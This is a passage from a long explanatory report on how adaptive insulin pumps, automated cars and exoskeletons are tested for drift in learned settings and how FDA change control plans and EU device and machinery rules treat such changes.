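In the pivotal study, 240 people used the pump for 13 weeks and chose their own targets. The table uses figures from the FDA's summary. Each cell gives the average time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, then the median time below 70.

| Target | Children, 2 weeks | Adults, 2 weeks | Children, 13 weeks | Adults, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 mg/dL | 71.2% / 0.9% | 72.5% / 0.5% | 68.4% / 1.5% | 75.6% / 1.0% |
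| 120 mg/dL | 66.8% / 0.3% | 70.9% / 0.4% | 67.5% / 1.2% | 73.4% / 0.9% |
| 130 mg/dL | 61.5% / 0.5% | 75.1% / 0.9% | 64.2% / 0.7% | 63.6% / 0.3% |
| 140 mg/dL | 64.8% / 0.1% | 67.6% / 0.1% | 59.2% / 0.6% | Too few users |
| 150 mg/dL | 53.5% / 0.5% | 63.7% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 0.1% | Too few users |

In the 13-week columns, a lower target goes with more time in range and slightly more time low. The target may not be the cause, because people who choose a high target differ from people who choose a low one. They may have had bad lows before, be more afraid of them, or be new to the pump.

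Self-selection could have a large effect on adults' results. The nine adults who chose a target of 130 mg/dL in the pivotal study were in range 63.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the 18 whom researchers assigned to that target in the earlier study. This 11.5-point gap is about as large as the difference between the 110 and 130 groups in the pivotal study. The groups are small and the studies differed in length, so self-selection may not explain all of the gap. Comparing the same people before and after they change target would help, although people also choose when to change.

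The 13-week trial covered the riskier end of the settings range well. Participants spent about 15,600 person-days at the 110 mg/dL setting, nearly three-quarters of the total in FDA's tables. The trial also gave the software time to adapt. Children's basal insulin averaged 0.47 units per kilogram a day with the pump, up from 0.36 before, while adults' barely changed. FDA's summary gives only group averages, so it doesn't show the largest change in any one child's learned rate.

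Time in range was lower outside the trial. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, it was 68% for children and 74% for adolescents and adults in the trial, and fell by only one or two percentage points in a three-month extension. In a year of data from almost 70,000 ordinary users, typical time in range was 61% for those under 18 and 66% for adults. Time below 70 mg/dL remained low, at 1.2% and 0.9%. Since time in range declined little during the extension, the difference probably comes more from who uses the pump, and how, than from months of adaptation.

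### A lower target without a new trial

Insulet extended the Omnipod 5's safety envelope in the riskier direction when it added a glucose target of 100 mg/dL. According to the decision summary reproduced by Innolitics, the company ran no new clinical study and relied on simulated patients and records from existing users.

The simulation used 125 digital twins, which are computer models fitted to clinical data so that each responds to food and insulin as a real person might. Each twin went through 72 scenarios, which combined:

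- therapy settings that were right, too strong or too weak;
- starting glucose of 70, 110, 200 or 250 mg/dL;
- no meal, an average meal or a large one;
- sugar to treat a low after 15 or 30 minutes.

Insulet had calibrated the twins on data from people using glucose targets of 110 and 120 mg/dL, then tested their predictions for a target of 130. The predictions were roughly right: moving the target from 110 to 130 cut time in range by 5.9 percentage points in the simulation and 5.6 in reality.

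For the second method, Insulet fitted a regression to data from 32,332 people who used targets of 110, 120 and 130 mg/dL, and extended the trend to a target of 100. The two methods gave closely matching results.

| | Real users at 110 mg/dL | Simulated at 100 | Extrapolated to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 63.4% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.3% | 0.5% | Not given |

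An extra 0.3% of the day below 70 mg/dL is about four minutes. Time below 54, where confusion becomes a danger, rose by only three minutes, but from a very small base. FDA (2025) accepted the evidence, and the company's summary concludes that the new target is non-inferior, meaning it is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin.

Both methods draw on data from much the same users and targets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with independent data. Insulet validated the twins by predicting the effect of a higher target, which makes lows rarer, but then used them to predict the effect of a lower one. In the validation, the twins overstated the change in time below 70 mg/dL (0.6 points against 0.4), so they may also overstate lows at a target of 100, but nobody had checked that. The regression has a similar problem, because a straight line will underestimate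 lows if they increase more steeply as the target approaches 70.

For a device that learns, the length of the runs matters more. Each simulation covered 12 hours, much less than the time between updates of the learned basal rate. The runs therefore tested the new target at a given learned rate, but not how that rate would change after weeks at the target. The user records are more useful for this because they covered an average of 568 days, but none came from people using a target of 100 mg/dL.

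A later trial, STRIVE, gives the forecast some support. The Omnipod 6 at 100 mg/dL led to 0.37 percentage points more time below 70 mg/dL than the Omnipod 5 at 110 mg/dL, close to what both methods had predicted. The Omnipod 6 also has a different learning rule, so this isn't a clean test of the forecast. Simulation was still a defensible choice for a 10 mg/dL step from a target that thousands of people already used, though it would have been much weaker evidence for a new learning rule.

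### A trial that made the software adapt

The Omnipod 6 had a new way of learning, which Insulet tested on people. In one phase of STRIVE, participants aimed for no more than three boluses a day. This tested the learning process directly, because the researchers changed the users' behaviour and watched how the software responded.

FDA's summary reports a learned value called the split factor but doesn't define it. It appears to be the share of daily insulin that the software treats as basal, which the Omnipod 5 assumes is half. Of 128 participants, 71 had an average split factor between 50 and 60%, and 19 had an average above 70%. The maximum is 75%, and 21 participants reached it at least once during their last three pods.

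Within four to six weeks, one participant in six had reached a hard limit. The trial therefore tested the device at its limits as well as its learning, and many customers who bolus rarely will probably reach a limit too. The summary doesn't separately report time below 70 mg/dL for the 21 participants who reached a limit, whose results a reviewer would most want to see.

The test for lows was also lenient. Participants spent 1.66% of the time below 70 mg/dL on the Omnipod 5, and the trial would have accepted an increase of up to 3 percentage points, which would have nearly tripled their time low. The actual result was 2.08%, and the statistics rule out an average increase of more than about 0.65 points. A maker whose device only just met the 3-point margin would have a much weaker case.

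### How much harm can a trial miss?

Time below 70 mg/dL is easy to measure because everyone has some. Severe lows are rare enough that a trial can miss them entirely.

Suppose automated dosing causes severe lows at a rate of r per person-year, where one person-year is one person using the pump for a year. The chance of seeing none in T person-years is e^(−rT). It falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so after a trial with no events, the true rate could still be as high as 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

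The pivotal study followed 240 people for 13 weeks, or about 60 person-years. The investigators attributed none of the three severe lows to automated delivery. With zero attributed events, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/60, or 5 per 100 person-years. At that rate, automated delivery would cause 5,000 severe lows a year among 100,000 users. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial had too few person-years to show that.

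The limit also holds only if the investigators judged each event correctly. If automation caused one of the three lows, the upper limit rises to about 8 per 100 person-years. The upper limit for ketoacidosis is also about 8, because FDA's summary lists the one case as possibly related to the device.

Doing better would take much larger trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 per 100 person-years takes 300 person-years without an event, and showing that it is below 1 per 1,000 takes 3,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one pump causes severe lows at twice the rate of another, say 10 per 100 person-years against 5, a trial needs about 470 person-years on each pump. Trials like these are impractical for cars. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe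 as human drivers.

FDA drew the same conclusion about the Omnipod 5. It wrote in its summary that the study was too small to assess differences in the rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis, and that it would order a study of the pump after it went on sale. Such orders are common for these devices. Innolitics reports that FDA ordered a similar study for Control-IQ, which had a trial of 168 people, and another for a controller tested on 175 people because those participants were not fully representative of the public.

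A study after sale can observe devices as they are after months of adaptation. The rule of three assumes a constant risk, so it treats a trial of 240 people for three months and one of 60 people for a year as equivalent, because both give 60 person-years. But only the second could reveal a harm that appears after six months of drift. *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults* describes a 12-month extension with 75 adults, which is long enough to see such drift but far too small to measure rare events.

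The main drawback of a study after sale is that customers bear the risk while researchers collect the evidence. Device records alone don't solve this problem, because they may not show whether users were harmed. The data behind the 100 mg/dL target cover roughly 50,000 person-years of use, but the outcomes in FDA's summary are glucose levels and insulin totals, not whether anyone needed help. Researchers have to ask users about severe lows, as those in a year-long follow-up of Control-IQ did every month, and rely on them to answer.

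### Too many combinations

The Omnipod 5 has one target to vary, but a car might learn five settings: its following gap, its speed in bends, how hard it accelerates, how late it brakes and how quickly it drops back after another car cuts in. Testing each setting at a low, middle and high value gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If each combination were tested for three days, as in the pre-pivotal study, one person would need two years to try them all.

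Testing only the two ends of each range leaves 32 combinations but may miss a problem in the middle. Another shortcut is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination, which takes only 11 well-chosen tests. In a 2001 study of medical device software recalls, Wallace and Kuhn found that testing all pairs would have exposed about 97% of the faults they could analyse. Those faults were mostly programming errors, but learned settings can also combine physically, as when step length and step duration determine speed.

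Monotonicity can further cut the number of settings to test. If moving a setting in one direction always makes the device less safe, the tester needs to check only the least safe end of its range. For example, the minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety grows with the follower's response time and the leader's braking, and shrinks as the follower's braking improves. Suppose the response time may be 0.5 to 1.0 s, the follower may brake at 4 to 6 m/s² and the leader at 6 to 8 m/s². The worst case is a response time of 1.0 s, with the follower braking at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, with the same acceleration of 2 m/s² as before, the minimum distance is then 103 m, and a car that keeps this distance is safe for every other combination in these ranges.

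The monotonicity argument fails when moving a setting too far in either direction can cause harm. An insulin pump has at least two worst cases, too much insulin and too little. The timing of an exoskeleton's push is harder still, because a push can be too early or too late and the best moment differs between wearers. A maker who claims monotonicity should have to prove it from the equations or show it with tests across the range of settings.

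When no such argument is available, software can search for the worst case. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren et al., 2018) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A learning program controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and scored higher for collisions that needed less unusual behaviour. This directed the search towards the most likely failures without trying every possibility. For learned settings, the search could also control the driver's corrections. The search can miss failures, so finding none does not prove that the device is safe.

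Simulation can also estimate how often failures happen. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations around an automated car far more often than real traffic does, then corrected for the difference. If dangerous cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of one. They report estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than by ordinary driving. The correction requires knowing how common each situation is in real traffic. A maker can measure how often cars cut in, but before sale it can't know how many drivers will end up with a 1.0 s gap.

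### Simulated users who push, err and drift

To find out where settings will end up, a tester needs simulated users, including some difficult ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car starts with a following gap of 1.8 s. Each day it moves the gap 10% of the way towards what the driver seems to want, but by no more than 0.05 s and never below a hard limit of 0.8 s. There is no separate cap on the total change.

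| Simulated driver | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always wants 1.5 s | Settles at 1.5 s |
| Pushing | Always wants 0.5 s | Reaches the 0.8 s limit on day 21 |
| Erring | Wants 1.8 s, but on one day in ten presses the pedal by accident, which the car takes as a wish for 0.8 s | Averages about 1.74 s |
| Drifting | Always wants 0.1 s less than the present gap | Reaches the 0.8 s limit on day 100 |

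The software works perfectly for the steady driver. With the pushing driver, the step cap provides only a short delay. The erring driver's mistakes don't cancel out because they all go in one direction, although here the step cap keeps the effect small.

The drifting driver is the easiest to miss because the gap shrinks by only 0.01 s a day and would still be inside the envelope, at 0.89 s, after a 13-week trial. Capping the total change at 0.4 s would stop the gap at 1.4 s for both the pushing and the drifting driver, and rerunning the same test would confirm that the cap works.

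### When the simulator shares the designer's assumptions

A designer who believes that each driver has one fixed preference will probably write software to learn it, then test the software on simulated drivers who have one. The software will pass every test, and drift will never appear. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' safety filter assumes that the car ahead never changes speed, so it would pass every test in a simulator where that is true.

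Insulet's digital twins have a milder version of this problem. In every scenario, a twin whose glucose goes low gets sugar within 15 or 30 minutes. Real people sleep through lows, and those are often the ones that become severe. Too-strong therapy settings partly simulate users who enter food they haven't eaten, but the error in those settings stays fixed for 12 hours, while a user may keep adding false meals because the last one didn't work.

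Some errors are hard to anticipate. An FDA recall notice describes a fault in the Omnipod 5's iPhone app that appeared when users changed their phone's region to one that writes decimals with a comma. The app didn't recognise the comma, so it could read 0.1 units as 1 unit. No model of glucose or user preferences would have produced that error. Tests with real people can catch such errors, but not reliably. Insulet had 64 people try the original version in simulated use. Even if all 64 had used it without a mistake, the test could have missed an error that affects almost one user in twenty.

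Makers can reduce the overlap by having a separate team write the simulated users without seeing the learning rule. They can also replay recorded behaviour from real users, including accidental inputs. However, those users were reacting to a different device. A driver who never braked at a 1.8 s gap might well have braked at 1.2 s, but the recording can't show whether they would have.

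## Getting changes to an adaptive medical device approved

After testing an adaptive device, its maker still needs a regulator to accept it, and then has to know which later changes need their own approval. In the United States, a device is still the one FDA cleared when its cleared algorithm adjusts a setting within the cleared limits, but it may need a new submission if the maker changes the algorithm or those limits.

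### Adaptation or modification?

Makers usually submit a 510(k) to show that their device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency's guidance on planned changes to AI-based medical software, restates that an existing device needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way.

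The Omnipod 5 re-estimates basal needs at every pod change, so the same glucose reading can lead to a different dose in June than in March. The manufacturer doesn't have to submit this change to FDA, because FDA cleared the rule that produces the estimate and the rule hasn't changed.

| Change | New US submission? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The pump relearns a user's basal rate | No | Trials before clearance |
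| A user picks another target in the cleared range | No | Trials before clearance |
| The maker lowers the lowest target from 110 to 100 mg/dL | Yes, cleared December 2025 | Simulations and user records |
| The maker changes what the basal rate learns from (Omnipod 6) | Yes, cleared June 2026 | Trial with 132 people |
| The maker offers the same algorithm to a new group (Control-IQ+) | Yes, cleared February 2025 | Trial with 319 people |
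| The maker retrains a model that predicts glucose | Probably, unless an authorised plan covers it | Depends on the plan |

Software can need a new submission even when it hasn't changed. Tandem needed one to add adults with type 2 diabetes to the users of Control-IQ+, although it left the algorithm's design unchanged, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces. In its 13-week trial, HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with the pump and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it. Adding a new group of users raises a further concern for software that learns, because its settings may settle at values they never reached with earlier users.

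Whether a retrained predictor needs a new submission depends largely on what the maker claims it can do. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a maker has permission to retrain a hospital monitor to give fewer false alarms. The retrained model turns out to also predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker can release the model, but needs a new submission to advertise the prediction.

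The line is harder to draw when software changes its own model instead of a setting. FDA calls this continuous learning and treats it as a modification, even if nobody at the company makes the change. The guidance doesn't explain when a personal setting becomes part of the model. The exoskeleton software that updates its estimate of a wearer's preferences after every comparison could fall on either side, so before filing, its maker should ask FDA through the Q-Submission Program, the agency's formal process for such questions.

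*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes a Chinese ban on adaptive learning in devices in use, under which the algorithm must always give the same result for the same inputs. A pump that relearns basal insulin meets this requirement if the user's insulin history counts as an input, but not if the glucose reading is the only input.

### The US rule for automated insulin software

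Automated insulin software has its own US regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, which calls it an interoperable automated glycemic controller. FDA created the category in 2019 for the original Control-IQ and published the text in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The software is in class II, and every product of this type must meet the same special controls:

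- **Clinical data.** The data must represent the intended users and realistic situations. FDA can also require the maker to collect data after sale to look for rare harms.
- **Limits on use.** The label must rule out use by children unless evidence shows that it is safe for them. It must also identify any other groups for whom the software is unsafe and name the compatible insulins.
- **Connected devices.** The software may take readings only from glucose sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative. Treatment must stay safe when the connection drops or data arrive outside the specified bounds.
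- **Logging.** The software must record its commands and the pump's confirmations, as well as malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. The records must remain available for an "adequate period", which the regulation doesn't define.

The regulation also requires a study of whether users can operate the system safely, and a training plan.

The regulation does not address learning. FDA lists 12 risks, and none of them is a gradual change in the software's behaviour. The closest is inappropriate drug delivery. However, the regulation requires makers to show that they have controlled every hazard in the final design, so a reviewer can ask them to treat gradual change as a hazard.

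A more practical gap in the logging rule is that a log that met the minimum would show every dose, but not the learned rate behind it or that rate's earlier values. According to FDA's Omnipod 6 summary, the system stores up to 90 days of insulin history, which is too short to reveal a year of drift unless someone keeps copies elsewhere. Makers should also log each change to a learned setting, with the old value, the new value and the data that led to it.

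### Predetermined change control plans

A maker that knows what it will want to change can ask for permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The plan lists future changes, with their tests and limits, and FDA authorises it together with the device. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that Congress explicitly allowed these plans in 2022, although FDA had already accepted some.

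FDA (2025) reissued its guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part structure; the details below come from the December 2024 text. The guidance isn't binding, so makers may propose another way to meet the law. A plan contains:

- **A description of modifications**, which lists each change and what the device will do afterwards. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
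- **A modification protocol**, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set beforehand. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must not release the change.
- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, its effect on the other changes, and the cumulative effect of them all.

The protocol should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed.

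In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built software to manage such comparisons and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After they deliberately contaminated the training data, one update detected 70.2% of cases. This was above the fixed minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the original model's 72.3%. The software allowed a drop of only 1.5 points from the original, so it sent the update to clinicians for review.

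US law also sets a fixed baseline for a new 510(k). The maker must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes made under a plan. But once FDA clears a later submission that includes those changes, the changed device can become the baseline for the next one, just as each approval moves the reference point for the 30% rule in the McGill insulin trial.

A maker can't use a plan to change what the device is for, and generally can't use one to change which patients it is for. Even with a plan, Tandem would almost certainly have needed a separate submission to move into type 2 diabetes. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an illegal device, which FDA can seize.

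### Automatic updates and updates for one patient

The plan should state whether software makes each change automatically or a person reviews it first. It should also state whether the change applies to every device or only to one site or patient and, if it is limited, which local conditions justify it. An exoskeleton that retunes itself for its wearer makes changes without prior human review, and each change applies to only one patient, so the maker may end up with as many versions as there are patients.

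The FDA is cautious about automatic changes in its guidance. It "will consider" plans that include them, advises makers to discuss such plans early, and suggests guardrails that define the range of the changes. It also asks makers how often they expect to update the device, from less than once a year to continuously. It gives no numerical requirements for the guardrails or the update frequency.

A range caps the total drift. An update frequency limits the speed of drift only if the plan also caps the size of each update, which the guidance doesn't call for. Without that cap, a single weekly update could cross the whole range.

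The guidance's closest example to an adaptive physical device is software that recommends ventilator settings. Under the plan, the maker retrains the software for patients with a particular condition and releases the new version only at the sites where it applies. A clinician still enters the settings. In a second version of the example, the plan lists the change, but the maker needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. In all six of the guidance's examples, the maker carries out the change, and none shows a device that modifies its own model while a patient uses it.

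### An example plan for an exoskeleton

Suppose the FDA has cleared a hip exoskeleton for use in clinics by people relearning to walk after a stroke. A therapist sets the strength and timing of its push, and the maker now wants the software to adjust both. For one patient, the therapist chose a peak torque of 8 N·m. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
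| Change | Software retunes the push for each patient automatically |
| Range | 6 to 9 N·m; timing within 3% of a stride of the therapist's setting |
| Frequency and step cap | Once a week, between sessions; at most 0.5 N·m and 1% of a stride |
| What stays fixed | The learning rule, the safety filter and the hard limit of 12 N·m |
| Bench test | Run the device at all four combinations of highest and lowest torque with earliest and latest timing |
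| Patient test | 40 patients for 12 weeks, half with retuning off |
| Pass marks | At most 1 extra stumble per 1,000 steps; gain in unaided walking speed no more than 0.05 m/s smaller |
| Stopping rule for one patient | After a fall or skin injury, stop learning until a therapist has reviewed the settings |
| Stopping rule for all patients | If more than 10% reach 9 N·m within a month, turn off retuning everywhere and investigate |
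| Notice to patient and therapist | "Assistance is now 8.5 N·m. Your therapist set 8.0 on 3 March." |

The software may reduce the torque by 2 N·m but raise it by only 1 N·m, so that patients keep using their own effort. The impact assessment should explain this choice and consider whether a stronger push is still safe when it comes earlier. The bench test varies torque and timing together for this reason.

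The patient test would provide fewer than five person-years of use with retuning on, far too little to measure the rate of rare injuries such as fractures. The rule that stops retuning for everyone is therefore an important part of the plan. To apply that rule, the maker must collect the learned settings from devices in use.

The guidance also covers plans for returning a device to an earlier version. Here, the therapist could restore the 8 N·m setting in steps of 0.5 N·m.

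The maker would probably need a new submission to allow 10 N·m later. That torque is below the hard limit, but the plan covers only torques up to 9 N·m. The maker would also need a new submission to send the exoskeleton home with patients.

### Do any authorised plans cover adaptation in use?

There appear to be no authorised plans publicly known to let a device adapt by itself in use. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* reports that few AI devices have an authorised plan at all. The first plan in the study dates from the third quarter of 2023. Afdideh and colleagues note that AI devices on the market are generally locked, meaning that their models don't change until the maker releases a new version.

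One plan that a maker has used covers Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the maker retrained a locked model and tested it on patients whose data it had kept out of the training. The update had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. This was periodic retraining, so the model did not learn from each patient during use.

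A plan for adaptation in use could still exist without being visible. The study that RAPS describes found a list of modifications for only 90% of plans and a modification protocol for 83%. Only 72% reported every element the study looked for, including an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Among plans that covered notification, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and 33% on messages in the device's interface. Few patients would reread the instructions to learn about a change such as an exoskeleton pushing harder.

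### What changed at FDA in 2026

FDA's new quality system regulation, which took effect in February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, applies even to changes too small to require a submission. In its Omnipod 6 letter, FDA reminds Insulet that it must review, approve and document design changes whether or not the agency reviews them.

In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. Its broader guidance on AI devices has been in draft since January 2025. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency wants to finalise that guidance within the next 12 months.

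The guidance on change control plans for devices without AI has been a draft since August 2024, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It may matter for insulin pumps, because a simple learning formula may not count as AI. The database entry reproducing the clearance of the updated Omnipod 5 algorithm (FDA, 2025) has "N/A" under AI.

In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) also propose three measures for evaluating devices that change repeatedly. Learning is how much an update improves the model on current data, potential is how much performance shifts because the data changed, and retention is how much earlier knowledge the model keeps. In simulations, models learned and retained well when the patient population changed gradually, but when it changed rapidly, learning more meant retaining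 less.

These measures would help a maker tell whether an exoskeleton retuned for a patient's fast walking still works when the patient is tired and walking slowly. The results would depend on whether the maker scored comfort, the patient's own effort or both.

### How the European Union treats changes

The EU has no equivalent of the US plan for medical devices. Its Medical Device Regulation relies on notified bodies, independent organisations that certify most devices before sale. For the highest-risk class, which includes closed-loop insulin systems, the notified body must approve any change to a certified device that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. More generally, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the EU as controlling changes mainly through notified bodies and makers' quality systems.

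The Regulation uses the term "significant change" more narrowly, to determine whether a device can stay on sale under a certificate from the older EU directives. An official guidance document, MDCG 2020-3, explains which changes are significant, but only for those certificates, so it doesn't settle the question for a newer device.

In the EU too, a pump that relearns basal insulin by a certified rule would probably need no new approval, while a new learning rule would. The main difference is that a European maker has no established way to get a series of future changes approved at once. The EU AI Act has its own provision for planned changes, but makers must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation.

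Other countries may move closer to the US approach. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), is meant to help countries write their own rules. It covers software with or without AI and, according to Medmarc, assumes that the intended use stays the same. Australia's regulator has published a draft of its own.

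### Does advance approval make devices safer?

Supporters argue that advance approval gets improvements to patients sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without it, repeated reviews could delay useful changes to systems that learn from clinical use.

Insulet's recent clearances suggest how much time a plan could save. FDA cleared the lower glucose target 176 days after receiving the submission, and the Omnipod 6 after 56 days. A plan would remove such waits but not the testing, because the maker must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to FDA. Each participant spent 12 to 14 weeks in the Omnipod 6 trial, which is longer than FDA's review took. A plan would save much more time for a device that makes many small changes, since a maker could not file a 510(k) every time an exoskeleton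 retuned itself.

Critics object that a plan moves judgement from the regulator to the maker. The maker runs the tests, decides whether a change has passed and releases it, and FDA does not intend to review it again. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) notes serious criticism of FDA's original proposal, which suggested that adaptive systems might not need ongoing regulatory review.

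FDA approves the pass marks in advance, so the maker has less freedom than this objection implies. But the maker proposes the pass marks, and FDA's guidance sets no minimum. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) finds that current guidance doesn't specify how to quantify safety over time, and proposes that regulators review a system more often when it operates close to its safety thresholds. Afdideh and colleagues also find that US and EU rules lack numerical thresholds.

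There is only weak evidence that FDA would notice a bad plan later. According to a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, the reporting system is insufficient for assessing the devices' safety. A gradual decline in performance isn't an adverse event, so makers don't have to report it. If an exoskeleton's assistance slowly increased for months without injuring anyone, FDA might never hear of it.

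Nobody appears to have compared injury rates for devices with and without plans, so neither side can show directly how plans affect safety. The law lets FDA answer part of the objection by requiring the maker, as a condition of a plan, to notify the agency when a device doesn't work as the plan intended. For an adaptive device, that condition could include regular reports of how far learned settings have moved and how many users have reached each limit.

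## Certifying machines that modify their own behaviour

In Europe, the maker of an exoskeleton that helps factory workers lift boxes has to certify it as a machine, because it isn't a medical device. From 20 January 2027, the main law for machines will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Some older guides give the date as 14 January, which the EU has since corrected. The regulation covers most powered equipment, from circular saws to industrial robots, but excludes cars, which need type approval.

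### When a maker needs an outside assessor

For most machines, the maker checks the design, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark without involving anyone else. Annex I lists the exceptions. Products in its Part A always need a notified body, and two of the six Part A categories involve machine learning. The first is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The second is machinery with an embedded system of the same kind that has not been sold separately, for which the notified body has to assess only the embedded system.

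A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes near, and its failure could increase a risk.

Part B lists products such as chainsaws and devices that detect people. Their makers can do without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that meets them counts as meeting the law.

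A notified body can examine a sample of the product, examine each unit, or approve the maker's quality system. Examining a sample is awkward for a machine that learns, because each unit starts to differ from the sample once somebody uses it. The maker and the notified body could treat the learning rule and its limits as the approved type, instead of the sample's settings, but the regulation doesn't specify whether they may.

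### What a machine may learn

Annex III's design requirements apply regardless of who does the assessment. The maker must establish the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. The control system must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether an operator makes the change or the machine generates it while learning. This nearly makes hard limits compulsory, but Annex III doesn't require a step cap or a total cap, so a setting can still drift anywhere inside the envelope.

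Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy have three further requirements:

- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- They must allow recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

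The first requirement mentions movement but not force. An exoskeleton can push too hard without leaving its movement space, so its force limit has to come from the general rule on hazardous changes. The recording requirement covers safety systems, so it may not cover a comfort layer that slowly raises assistance. Another clause requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software or its configuration, which might include changes to learned settings. A careful maker would log these changes anyway and keep the logs for longer than a year.

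The risk assessment must also cover any hazards the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, from the ways the machine is designed to change its behaviour. For an exoskeleton, that means assessing the most extreme settings the learning software can reach.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Most machine-learning models learn only during development and stay the same after sale. A broad reading of the term includes these models because learning produced their behaviour, while a narrow reading includes only models that keep learning in use.

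Two organisations that assess machines favour the broad reading. Intertek (2025) argues that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from training itself, so freezing a model doesn't remove it. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a working definition that covers training before and during operation. Both sell assessment services and would gain work from this reading, but their argument is good. In the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the European Union justifies outside assessment by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen neural network still depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning.

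The wording fits the narrow reading better. If all machine learning were self-evolving, the regulation would not need to mention both machine learning and self-evolving behaviour. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats them as separate properties. Annex III also describes evolution as happening during a machine's life, after its maker has sold it.

Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition, at least once it is in use, but it may not meet the second, because its behaviour was determined by training rather than written by a programmer. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, points out that many gradations are possible between the recital's two extremes.

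No official body has settled the question. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and its expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. None of those chapters covers learned safety functions, and the draft on that subject still lacked full approval in October. The Commission's guide won't be binding. According to the minutes of the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), binding interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice.

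Standards don't help yet either. At that meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines use AI-based safety systems. A year later, participants at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) were still raising concerns about gaps in the standards, and guidance on AI was pending.

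For some products, both readings currently require a notified body. A camera that detects people with a frozen network is in Part A on the broad reading. On the narrow reading it is in Part B, where its maker can avoid a notified body only by following standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised machinery standards for AI are available, so the maker cannot yet use that exception.

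The narrow and broad readings differ for a frozen safety function inside a machine that Annex I doesn't otherwise list, such as a factory exoskeleton. Only the narrow reading lets the maker assess the function without a third party. Until a Court ruling or the guide confirms that reading, a maker is safer planning for the broad one, because a missing certificate can get the product withdrawn from sale, which is worse than paying for an unnecessary certificate.

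### Classifying an exoskeleton

Suppose a powered exoskeleton supports the hips during lifting. Its software learns how much torque each worker prefers, between 5 and 25 newton metres (N·m), and a fixed limiter with its own sensor keeps the torque from exceeding 30 N·m. These figures are invented.

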